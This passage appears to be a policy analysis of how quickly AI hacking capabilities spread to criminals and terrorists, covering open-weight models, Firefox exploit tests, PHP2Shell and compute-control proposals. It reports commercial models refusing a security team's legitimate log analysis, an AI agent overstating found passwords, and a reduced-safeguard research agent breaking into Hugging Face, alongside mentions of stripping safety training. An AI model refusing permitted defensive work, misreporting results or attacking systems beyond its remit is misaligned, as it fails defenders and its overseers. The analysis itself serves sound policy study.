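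The best start date for measuring the delay depends on how the measurement will be used. For a comparison with cryptography or drones, the count should start on the day the developer first had the capability. For people who have to fix software before criminals can attack it, the count should start later, when they can first use the model, because a model confined to the lab doesn't help them. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws. Their preparation time began in April, while other companies had to wait for the fixes or for a comparable model they could use themselves.

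### What a downloaded model needs

The weights of the largest open models are too big for any ordinary computer. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as in the three-trillion-parameter class and reports that its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 20 of them. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so this requires three servers, or 24 chips. Renting them at $3.40 per chip per hour, the price assumed above for factoring, costs about $2,000 a day.

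Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces computation but not memory use. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips needed, usually with some loss of quality. CAISI similarly ran a version of the smaller GLM-5.2 with one byte per parameter instead of two on rented data-centre chips, and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that there was no important loss of quality.

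A criminal gang can afford $2,000 a day, but it also needs somebody to set up the servers and keep them running, and software that lets the model run commands and read the results. UK AISI supplied that software and a standard collection of hacking tools, and in "The Last Ones" it also gave the models a first foothold in the network. An attacker has to find a foothold in each victim's network. People who want to avoid servers can run a smaller, weaker model on a consumer graphics card.

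Most users will find it easier to pay a hosting company to run the model. The hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Hosting restores some of the control lost by publishing the weights, because the host can keep records and ban customers. But a banned customer can switch to another host, or rent servers and run the same weights privately. Either would take some money and perhaps a few days of work.

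## What happened after capable AI models became available

By early September 2026, anyone who could rent a few servers could run a model nearly as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. This counts as first possession by criminals. There is much less public evidence of effective use, which would mean that a group had broken into a computer system with such a model.

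### A restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the model had found and exploited zero-days in testing. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. It warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe".

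Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 published Firefox patches and another 8 from 21 Windows patches, even though Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code. The models Anthropic already sold to the public could do some of this work too when testers switched off their safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore kept a better tool from attackers, but anyone who got past the public models' safeguards already had a fairly good one. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote in June that people in the industry found the restricted model useful but "not magical".

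On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically speed up cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

The defenders' head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Before that, Z.ai had given access to the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

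### Six versions of Firefox

Mozilla adds security fixes to the Firefox browser's public source code before it ships them to users. In the meantime, attackers can read the fixes and work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into attacks on its own. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 in computing for each. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and none of the companies hosting the model blocked the work.

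The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after the preparation is done. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, much of it on building a realistic test environment. It spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome but never broke it. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so repeating the result should now be harder.

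Even so, this is a better position than criminals had with EternalBlue or Coruna, which reached them only after the patches had shipped. An exploit built from an unshipped fix works on a fully updated browser until the next release. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt this is fast enough.

### PHP2Shell

The first large scare came from two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Security researchers found them during defensive audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in, and they affected versions as old as 5.4, released in 2012. The PHP Foundation issued emergency patches on 21 October 2026.

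Word of the flaws spread before the patches came out. Attackers first tried to exploit them on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and mass activity began shortly after the patches' release. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected. Japanese banks still went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

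Millions of attempts can come from a few attackers, because one automated tool can send thousands of requests. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), from the security company OffSeq, counted only nine addresses attacking its decoy servers in 48 hours, one of which sent 269 requests. These decoys could not be broken into, so they cannot show whether an attack would have worked. Another researcher set up decoys that had the flaws, and attackers had broken into them by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of a wider wave of attacks.

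A few PHP maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). The AI audits had therefore rediscovered a bug that people had already found and left unfixed, which makes AI's part look smaller. Ferreira's headline also describes an exploit that "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the officials' accounts from October, though attacks may have grown worse by then.

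On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same way in after the patches. Many servers also run old versions of PHP, which gives thieves neglected targets like those that made Coruna worth using after Apple's patches. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) still discussed whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

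PHP2Shell is weak evidence about open-weight models. The auditors used closed models from OpenAI and Google, and no public evidence shows that the attackers used AI. The danger came from the leak, which gave attackers a few days to exploit flaws that website owners could not yet patch.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the April warnings were wrong. He wrote that GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos Preview, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of the existing trend. The warnings about open weights were in effect a testable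 prediction, and he thought events were proving it false.

PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws followed within weeks, and people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong (Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (30 October 2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people who had calmly predicted a period of instability.

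His defence is that he saw plenty of technology companies working very hard to keep people safe, but no public infrastructure going down. He also gave little weight to news that hackers might have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has always had large thefts. That history is a good reason not to attribute another theft to AI, although it doesn't rule out AI's involvement.

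Some of the April warnings were strong enough to test against later events. Lambert quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin as saying it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. In the two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nothing happened that people would ordinarily call a disaster.

But Lambert's comparison has a serious weakness, because he used what happened in September to judge what a leak in April would have done. By September, defenders had already had the head start that Fasano and colleagues describe. After an April leak, attackers would have started looking for the same flaws when defenders did. How much this matters depends on how many of the flaws defenders had fixed by September, and on how many the attackers would have found and used.

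A month or two is also little time for criminals to learn that a model is worth the trouble, set it up and find victims. Islamic State took more than three years to turn the first easy-to-use quadcopter into a lethal weapon. Waiting for more evidence seems sensible because the Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 had a capability valuable to thieves from the month it became available. Lambert points out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the web page, but criminals have been doing that for decades, and the group that used Coruna put it on many web pages.

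Joshua Saxe, who writes on AI and security, offers arguments to both sides. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he worries about attackers who use altered open models to find zero-days in secret and to run long frauds with little human help. Yet in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) wants such models to be widely available. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more chips, and that attackers have less to gain because a skilled team can already break into any organisation it likes. He adds that AI tools for tricking people had existed for a few years without transforming crime.

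Lawfare cites an unnamed source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. Such commercial interests are a reason to check Anthropic's warnings against other people's tests. Epoch AI's results broadly support the warnings about what GLM-5.3 can do, but they don't show how much harm follows. Lambert was probably right that the most alarming predictions for the autumn were exaggerated, but he hasn't shown that an April leak would have been fine.

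### Criminals and states as customers

AI companies have the best records of actual use because they can see what their customers do. The clearest cases predate Mythos Preview and involved weaker models.

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services. The criminal used it to help break in, choose which files to take and decide how much to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000. Another criminal, who apparently could not have written the software unaided, sold AI-built ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker who was apparently after money and had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages,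 and moved on when a network was well defended.

State-backed hackers used AI in similar ways. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. That month Google described a program that Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine. The program used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model running on a hosting service, to write its commands. Saxe also cites work by Google and the security company CrowdStrike on attackers who use AI to write malware and short scripts during an operation.

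The extortion case became public before the Chinese one, so the lag between states and criminals was close to zero or negative. The government had no secret head start because it and the criminals were customers of the same company. For criminals, the lag that matters is the time a model takes to get from its developer to customers, and then to people who can use it without supervision.

None of these cases depended on a model discovering a previously unknown flaw. The AI mostly let one person do the work of several. That is a real help to a gang, but it is not the ability that worried Anthropic in April.

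### Why terrorist groups are slower

Terrorist groups have used AI mainly for propaganda. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that a group affiliated with al-Qaeda offered workshops on making images with AI and a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan has reportedly trained its propagandists in AI since 2023. After an attack in Bamiyan in May 2024, supporters circulated a news video with an AI-generated presenter. Using AI this way means a group doesn't need translators, or human presenters who could be arrested. It is unknown whether this wins recruits, since most propaganda fails however little it costs to make.

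Evidence that AI has helped with attacks is thinner. In May 2026 Indian investigators filed charges over a bombing in Delhi the previous November, reportedly alleging that the main accused had used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to build a rocket. Even if the allegation is true, the rocket research apparently didn't contribute to the attack, which used a car bomb. The allegation also doesn't separate ChatGPT's help from that of YouTube, which the novices in the Boston laboratory trial had found more useful than any single AI model. An earlier case involved no technical help. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot he thought of as his girlfriend.

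CSIS attributes terrorist groups' slow adoption of AI to the consequences of failure. A criminal whose fraud fails can try another victim, but a terrorist group whose bomb doesn't go off loses scarce materials and embarrasses itself. Experiments also give the police more chances to notice the group. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, so most groups already have a method that works, and few of their members are engineers who could develop another.

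Non-state groups adopt cheap products that others have already made reliable. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed bombs with the Memopark, a small Swiss gadget that reminded drivers when their parking ran out. Chatbots are just as easy to obtain, and CSIS counted 368,944 downloadable text models on one website in May 2026. But a chatbot can give wrong answers that sound certain, and errors matter more when mixing explosives than when writing a leaflet. Using one may also leave a record that police could find. Some jihadist groups base their authority on scripture and scholars, so a machine-written sermon may put off the people it is meant to attract.

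CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. The cases so far fit that forecast, though most involve ordinary chatbots. An AI agent that could do a whole job on its own would reduce a group's need for skilled members, but there is no public record of a terrorist group using one for an attack.

### Attacks that nobody reports

All this evidence is biased towards attacks that somebody noticed, traced and made public. Victims often don't report attacks, and those who do can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. AI companies can see only their own customers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private servers leaves no record with Z.ai, so the companies' reports will become less complete as attackers move to open models.

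A lack of confirmed cases proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in three serious attacks becomes public within about a month, and investigators can identify the model used in one in ten of those. Each attack then has a 1 in 30 chance of becoming a confirmed case. If criminals carried out 30 serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by early October, the chance of no confirmed case is (29/30)^30, or about 36 percent. With 100 attacks, it falls to about 3 percent. On these assumptions, Lambert's evidence is evidence against hundreds of attacks but is compatible with a few dozen.

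Counting all attacks, whether a person or a model wrote the code, would avoid the need to identify the model. But cybercrime was growing before these models existed, so researchers would need to compare any rise with the earlier trend. The steep rise in newly disclosed flaws, which Lambert also mentions, can't substitute for a count of attacks, because defenders found many of those flaws.

The delay before evidence appears depends on the kind of harm. If an attack shut down a power grid or a hospital network, the public would know the same day, so the lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that none has happened. Evidence from court cases takes longer. Indian investigators took six months to file the Delhi charges, and a similar case involving GLM-5.3 might not reach a court until 2027. Spying and quiet theft can stay hidden for years, as Buckeye's use of its private Windows flaw did.

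## Models and arguments that apply the history to AI

Forecasts of how fast dangerous AI will spread rely heavily on comparisons with older technologies because there are so few confirmed attacks to study. Forecasters will expect decades of delay if they compare AI to uranium, but hardly any if they compare it to encryption software.

### Which past case AI resembles

The answer depends on whether the developer offers the model only through a service or publishes its weights, so the table has a row for each case.

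| Capability | Can users copy it? | Can the supplier take it back? | Scarce equipment | Skill the user needs | Who had it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Yes | No | None | A lot in 1991, almost none by 2016 | Intelligence agency |
| Satellite pictures | Old pictures only | It can refuse the next order | The supplier's satellites | Little | Intelligence agencies |
| Consumer drone with a bomb | The design, but not the aircraft | Hardly | None | Some practice | Armed forces, for armed drones in general |
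| Software exploit | Yes | No, but a patch stops it working | None | Little to run it, a lot to write it | Agencies and their contractors, for the best ones |
| Nuclear bomb | No | No | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A lot | Government |
| Closed AI model | No | Yes | The developer's data centre | Little | Company |
| Open-weight AI model | Yes | No | Dozens of data-centre chips, for the largest | Some, to run the servers | Company |

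Closed models are most like satellite pictures, and open-weight models are most like PGP, except that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Kimi K3 just fits on 24 AI chips, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 for running it. At $3.40 per chip per hour, 64 chips cost about $5,200 a day.

A patch can make an exploit useless, but it does much less against a model that finds flaws, because the user can have the model look for another flaw. Drones differ from models in a more basic way, because somebody has to build, deliver, fly and maintain each one. Commey therefore compares open weights with the cheap drones used in Ukraine only in how both widen access.

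In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) matches different kinds of AI to different precedents. Rules like those for nuclear technology may suit dangerous AI that takes substantial resources to acquire and use and has physical parts that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but accessible, Vermeer points to genetic engineering as a precedent and advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption. By this test, a developer that publishes a model's weights can immediately move it from the first group towards the second.

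### When a company has it first

GCHQ kept its invention of public-key encryption secret for 27 years. An AI company can't easily keep its best model secret, because it has to sell access to pay for the next one. Much of the delay in the older cases came from a period when outsiders could not buy or copy the capability, and most of that period disappears when the first owner is a business.

The more useful precedents for AI are the delays that began when a product went on sale or a secret leaked. Criminals apparently used EternalBlue within 16 days of its publication. Militants were planning attacks with Google Earth about a year after it became free. Islamic State killed with a small drone 45 months after the Phantom quadcopter went on sale, but 15 years after the first Predator strikes.

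Business strategy also affects when a model's weights become public. Commey points out that a company may keep a model behind a service to protect its subscription income, even if this does nothing for security. Another may publish weights to undercut a competitor, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing GPT-2. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing it, and DeepSeek released R1's the same day. These delays did not depend on how hard the models were to copy.

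A company can still use a model for its own research before selling it. If that becomes more profitable than selling access, companies could again keep their models secret for long periods.

### A forecast from three delays

The time between a developer first using an ability and criminals using it effectively has three parts. The figures below are in months and apply to hacking.

| Delay | Short | Middle | Long | Basis |
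|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use to release | 1 | 3 | 6 | Assumed |
| Release to an open-weight match | 4 | 6 | 8 | Measured in tests |
| Open-weight match to effective use | 0.5 | 12 | 45 | Assumed, from EternalBlue, Google Earth and the Phantom |
| Total | 5.5 | 21 | 59 | |

Nobody seems to have measured the first delay. UK AISI put the second at 4 to 7 months in hacking tests and 4 to 8 months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It warns that the hacking result does not predict how far behind future open models will be. The third delay is a guess based on three very different technologies.

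The forecast therefore ranges from about half a year to five years. The measured part makes up 73 percent of the short total but only 14 percent of the long one, so better tests of AI models would do little to narrow the range. Research on how criminals take up new tools would help much more. The two extremes are also less likely than they look, because all three delays would have to be short, or all three long.

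Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, allows a first check. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar hacking ability, arrived in early September. Adding the third delay puts effective use between mid-September 2026 and June 2030, with September 2027 as the middle estimate. No case had been confirmed by early December, which is slight evidence against the earliest date and almost none against the others.

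Two shortcuts could give non-state groups the capability sooner than forecast. A thief who copied the weights from the developer would skip the second delay and perhaps part of the first. A criminal who got round a closed model's safeguards would not have to wait for an open one either. The forecast shouldn't be used for biological weapons, because the third delay would then include laboratory work, and no group has yet made a working germ weapon for mass killing.

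### Controls on computing power

Most proposals for lengthening these delays begin with controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large data centres are hard to hide, a seller can withhold a physical chip, the amount of computing a chip does can be measured, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to share, so they are harder to control.

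They also explain that such controls weaken over time because of the access effect. Limiting chips can keep the number of frontier developers small, but it can only delay the spread of any particular ability. Pilz and colleagues similarly conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders would address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

The cost formula can be used to estimate how long a control would delay a group. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, if a control made computing ten times as expensive for a group, costs would take ln(10)/ln(4) years, or about 20 months, to fall back to their earlier level. A hundredfold increase would delay the group by about 40 months. At the faster rate of 8.5-fold a year,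 the tenfold increase would delay it by only about 13 months.

Kembery doubts that controls on computing would catch the models that matter, because developers are learning to make small models more capable, train models across scattered computers and improve finished ones cheaply. Sastry and colleagues accept much of this, citing researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics chip. They would still leave small-scale computing alone, because monitoring everybody's computers would seriously invade privacy. They would instead use large data centres to protect people from what can be done with small-scale computing.

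That is a reasonable reply if defence is possible. But Commey notes that American chip controls can't stop a company from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

The claim that controls can delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it fits AI models better than weapons. No armed group is known to have built a nuclear bomb in the 81 years since the first one was built, and controls on uranium and plutonium are part of the reason. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which could block a biological attack even after the necessary knowledge has spread.

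### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a fuller system modelled on the controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It has three parts, all meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states:

1. *Compute security* means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need licences and inspectors would check data centres. A chip could estimate its own position from signal delays and switch itself off in the wrong country.
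2. *Information security* means protecting weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them. States would also agree not to publish models as capable as an expert virologist.
3. *AI security* means safeguards on the models that people can use, including identity checks for researchers who need dangerous material.

They think making the weights safe from a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers, so they don't try to. They worry more about publication, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. They expect China to cooperate for the same reason the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium, since neither country gains if terrorists get the material.

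The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* objects that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips are also a physical bottleneck, but they are less useful for enforcing controls because the number needed for a given AI task keeps falling, while a bomb always needs a substantial amount of uranium or plutonium. It is also much harder to find 64 chips running a downloaded model than a data centre large enough to train one.

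Hendrycks and colleagues reply that no single measure has to work perfectly. They add that non-proliferation "is not a permanent solution" but would give governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. That makes the proposal easier to defend, but its success then depends on how governments use the time. Their case is strongest for virology, where controls on DNA and laboratory supplies could back up the controls on models, and weakest for hacking, because developers have already published the weights of very capable models.

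### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that terrorists could eventually use AI to do enormous harm, but thinks that trying to keep the technology from them indefinitely would fail and would threaten people's freedom. She distinguishes between controlling whichever models are most advanced and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. She thinks only controlling a fixed ability would stop misuse, and that doing so gets harder every year.

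She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead treat the time between an ability's first appearance in AI models and its wide availability as an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power and water companies could improve their security, and governments could plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, build up disease monitoring and stockpile masks. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones.

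Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Water companies can't replace old control systems in four months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders less time. In the short case of the forecast above, defenders would have only four and a half months between a model's release and the point when criminals can use it effectively.

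Part of Toner's answer is to start earlier, because the buffer begins before any model has an ability if developers can predict that it is coming. She also supports limited delays to open releases. In early 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known germs. The Boston trial that summer found no detectable benefit on its main laboratory measure, so in that case the warning came early enough to be useful. Defenders had less notice for hacking, although some had a head start with Mythos Preview.

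Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests. She read them as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely, but the April 2025 version of their strategy also presents non-proliferation as a way to gain time. They still disagree about how much surveillance is justified to gain it. Toner's argument is stronger on hacking, where the ability has already spread and defenders can fix flaws. In biology, where an attack may be much easier than a defence, even a delay that requires intrusive surveillance might be worthwhile.

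### Who does withholding delay?

Both sides assume that withholding an AI model delays attackers more than defenders. Commey's mathematical model shows when that is false. It has three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its AI model; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use what is easy to get; and many scattered defenders.

Commey assumes that each of the groups looking for a substitute has a constant chance of finding one, as Ablon and Bogart did for the discovery of secret flaws. If the yearly rate is λ, the average wait is 1/λ years. The example rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. These are illustrations, not measurements. The model leads to five propositions:

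1. Withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if, and only if, the attackers find substitutes faster. (Later years count for less in this calculation.)
2. Immediate release adds most for those who would otherwise have waited longest. After one year at the example rates, it has added 50 percent of the model's usefulness for defenders and 39 percent for sophisticated attackers, if the model is equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers may gain nearly 100 percent.
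3. In a simplified version, there can be a rate of finding substitutes above which release is better than control. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, no such rate exists.
4. That rate is usually lower when a wider range of defenders adds more protection.
5. Giving selected defenders early access works only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

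If selected defenders deploy protections at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success in the fifth proposition is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's example value of 2.5 for μ, a five-month head start like the one after Mythos Preview succeeds 55 percent of the time. An unlimited head start would succeed only 72 percent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a whole year gives a chance of just 11 percent.

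Commey then compared four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions and are not the odds that each policy is right. Permanent control came out best 32.3 percent of the time when Commey widened the ranges and 7.7 percent when Commey narrowed them.

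The assumption in Commey's model that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently fits 2026 badly, because both groups could download GLM-5.3, the obvious substitute for Mythos Preview, on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such shared events, but an extension partly addresses this by adding a delay of up to nine months between a release and its effective use. With the example values, immediate release with safeguards then beats early access for defenders only if defenders put the AI model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do, and nobody has measured which group is faster.

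Safeguards have hindered a defender in at least one case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. The harm came without the need for a criminal and before the first of the three delays was over.

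### War zones and proxies

A group that downloads an AI model still has to learn how to use it in combat. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that groups gain this skill from smaller wars. Fighters travel to a war, learn what works and take the knowledge home, or a state trains and equips a group that fights on its behalf.

They break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage done by each success. War experience mainly affects the success rate, because it makes people more competent without giving them a new motive. They judge a near-term rise in that rate "likely or probable", but this judgement doesn't cover how large the rise would be.

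The evidence that people carry skills from one conflict to another is fairly good, though some examples are weaker than they first appear. Latin American cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but by one count, cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, before those reports. Ukrainian help to the Syrian group HTS reportedly played only a modest role. Kempkey and colleagues mention both problems. They also cite a finding that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home to join a plot, although those plots were more likely to cause deaths.

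They acknowledge a larger gap in their argument. People have carried ordinary military skills out of war zones, but nobody has yet seen them do the same with AI capabilities. They reply that people already use these routes and only what they carry would be new. That is plausible for weapons that combine AI with field experience, but much less so for hacking, which people can learn and practise from anywhere. They also suggest that AI could help a state build a network of allied militias in less than the four decades Iran took, but they are least confident in this idea because it has no precedent.

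Drones that coordinate with one another are the most likely first case of a state-only AI capability reaching non-state groups. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that lets one person choose a target while a group of drones coordinates the attack. If this software spreads as fast as first-person-view drones did, an armed group could be using it by 2027.
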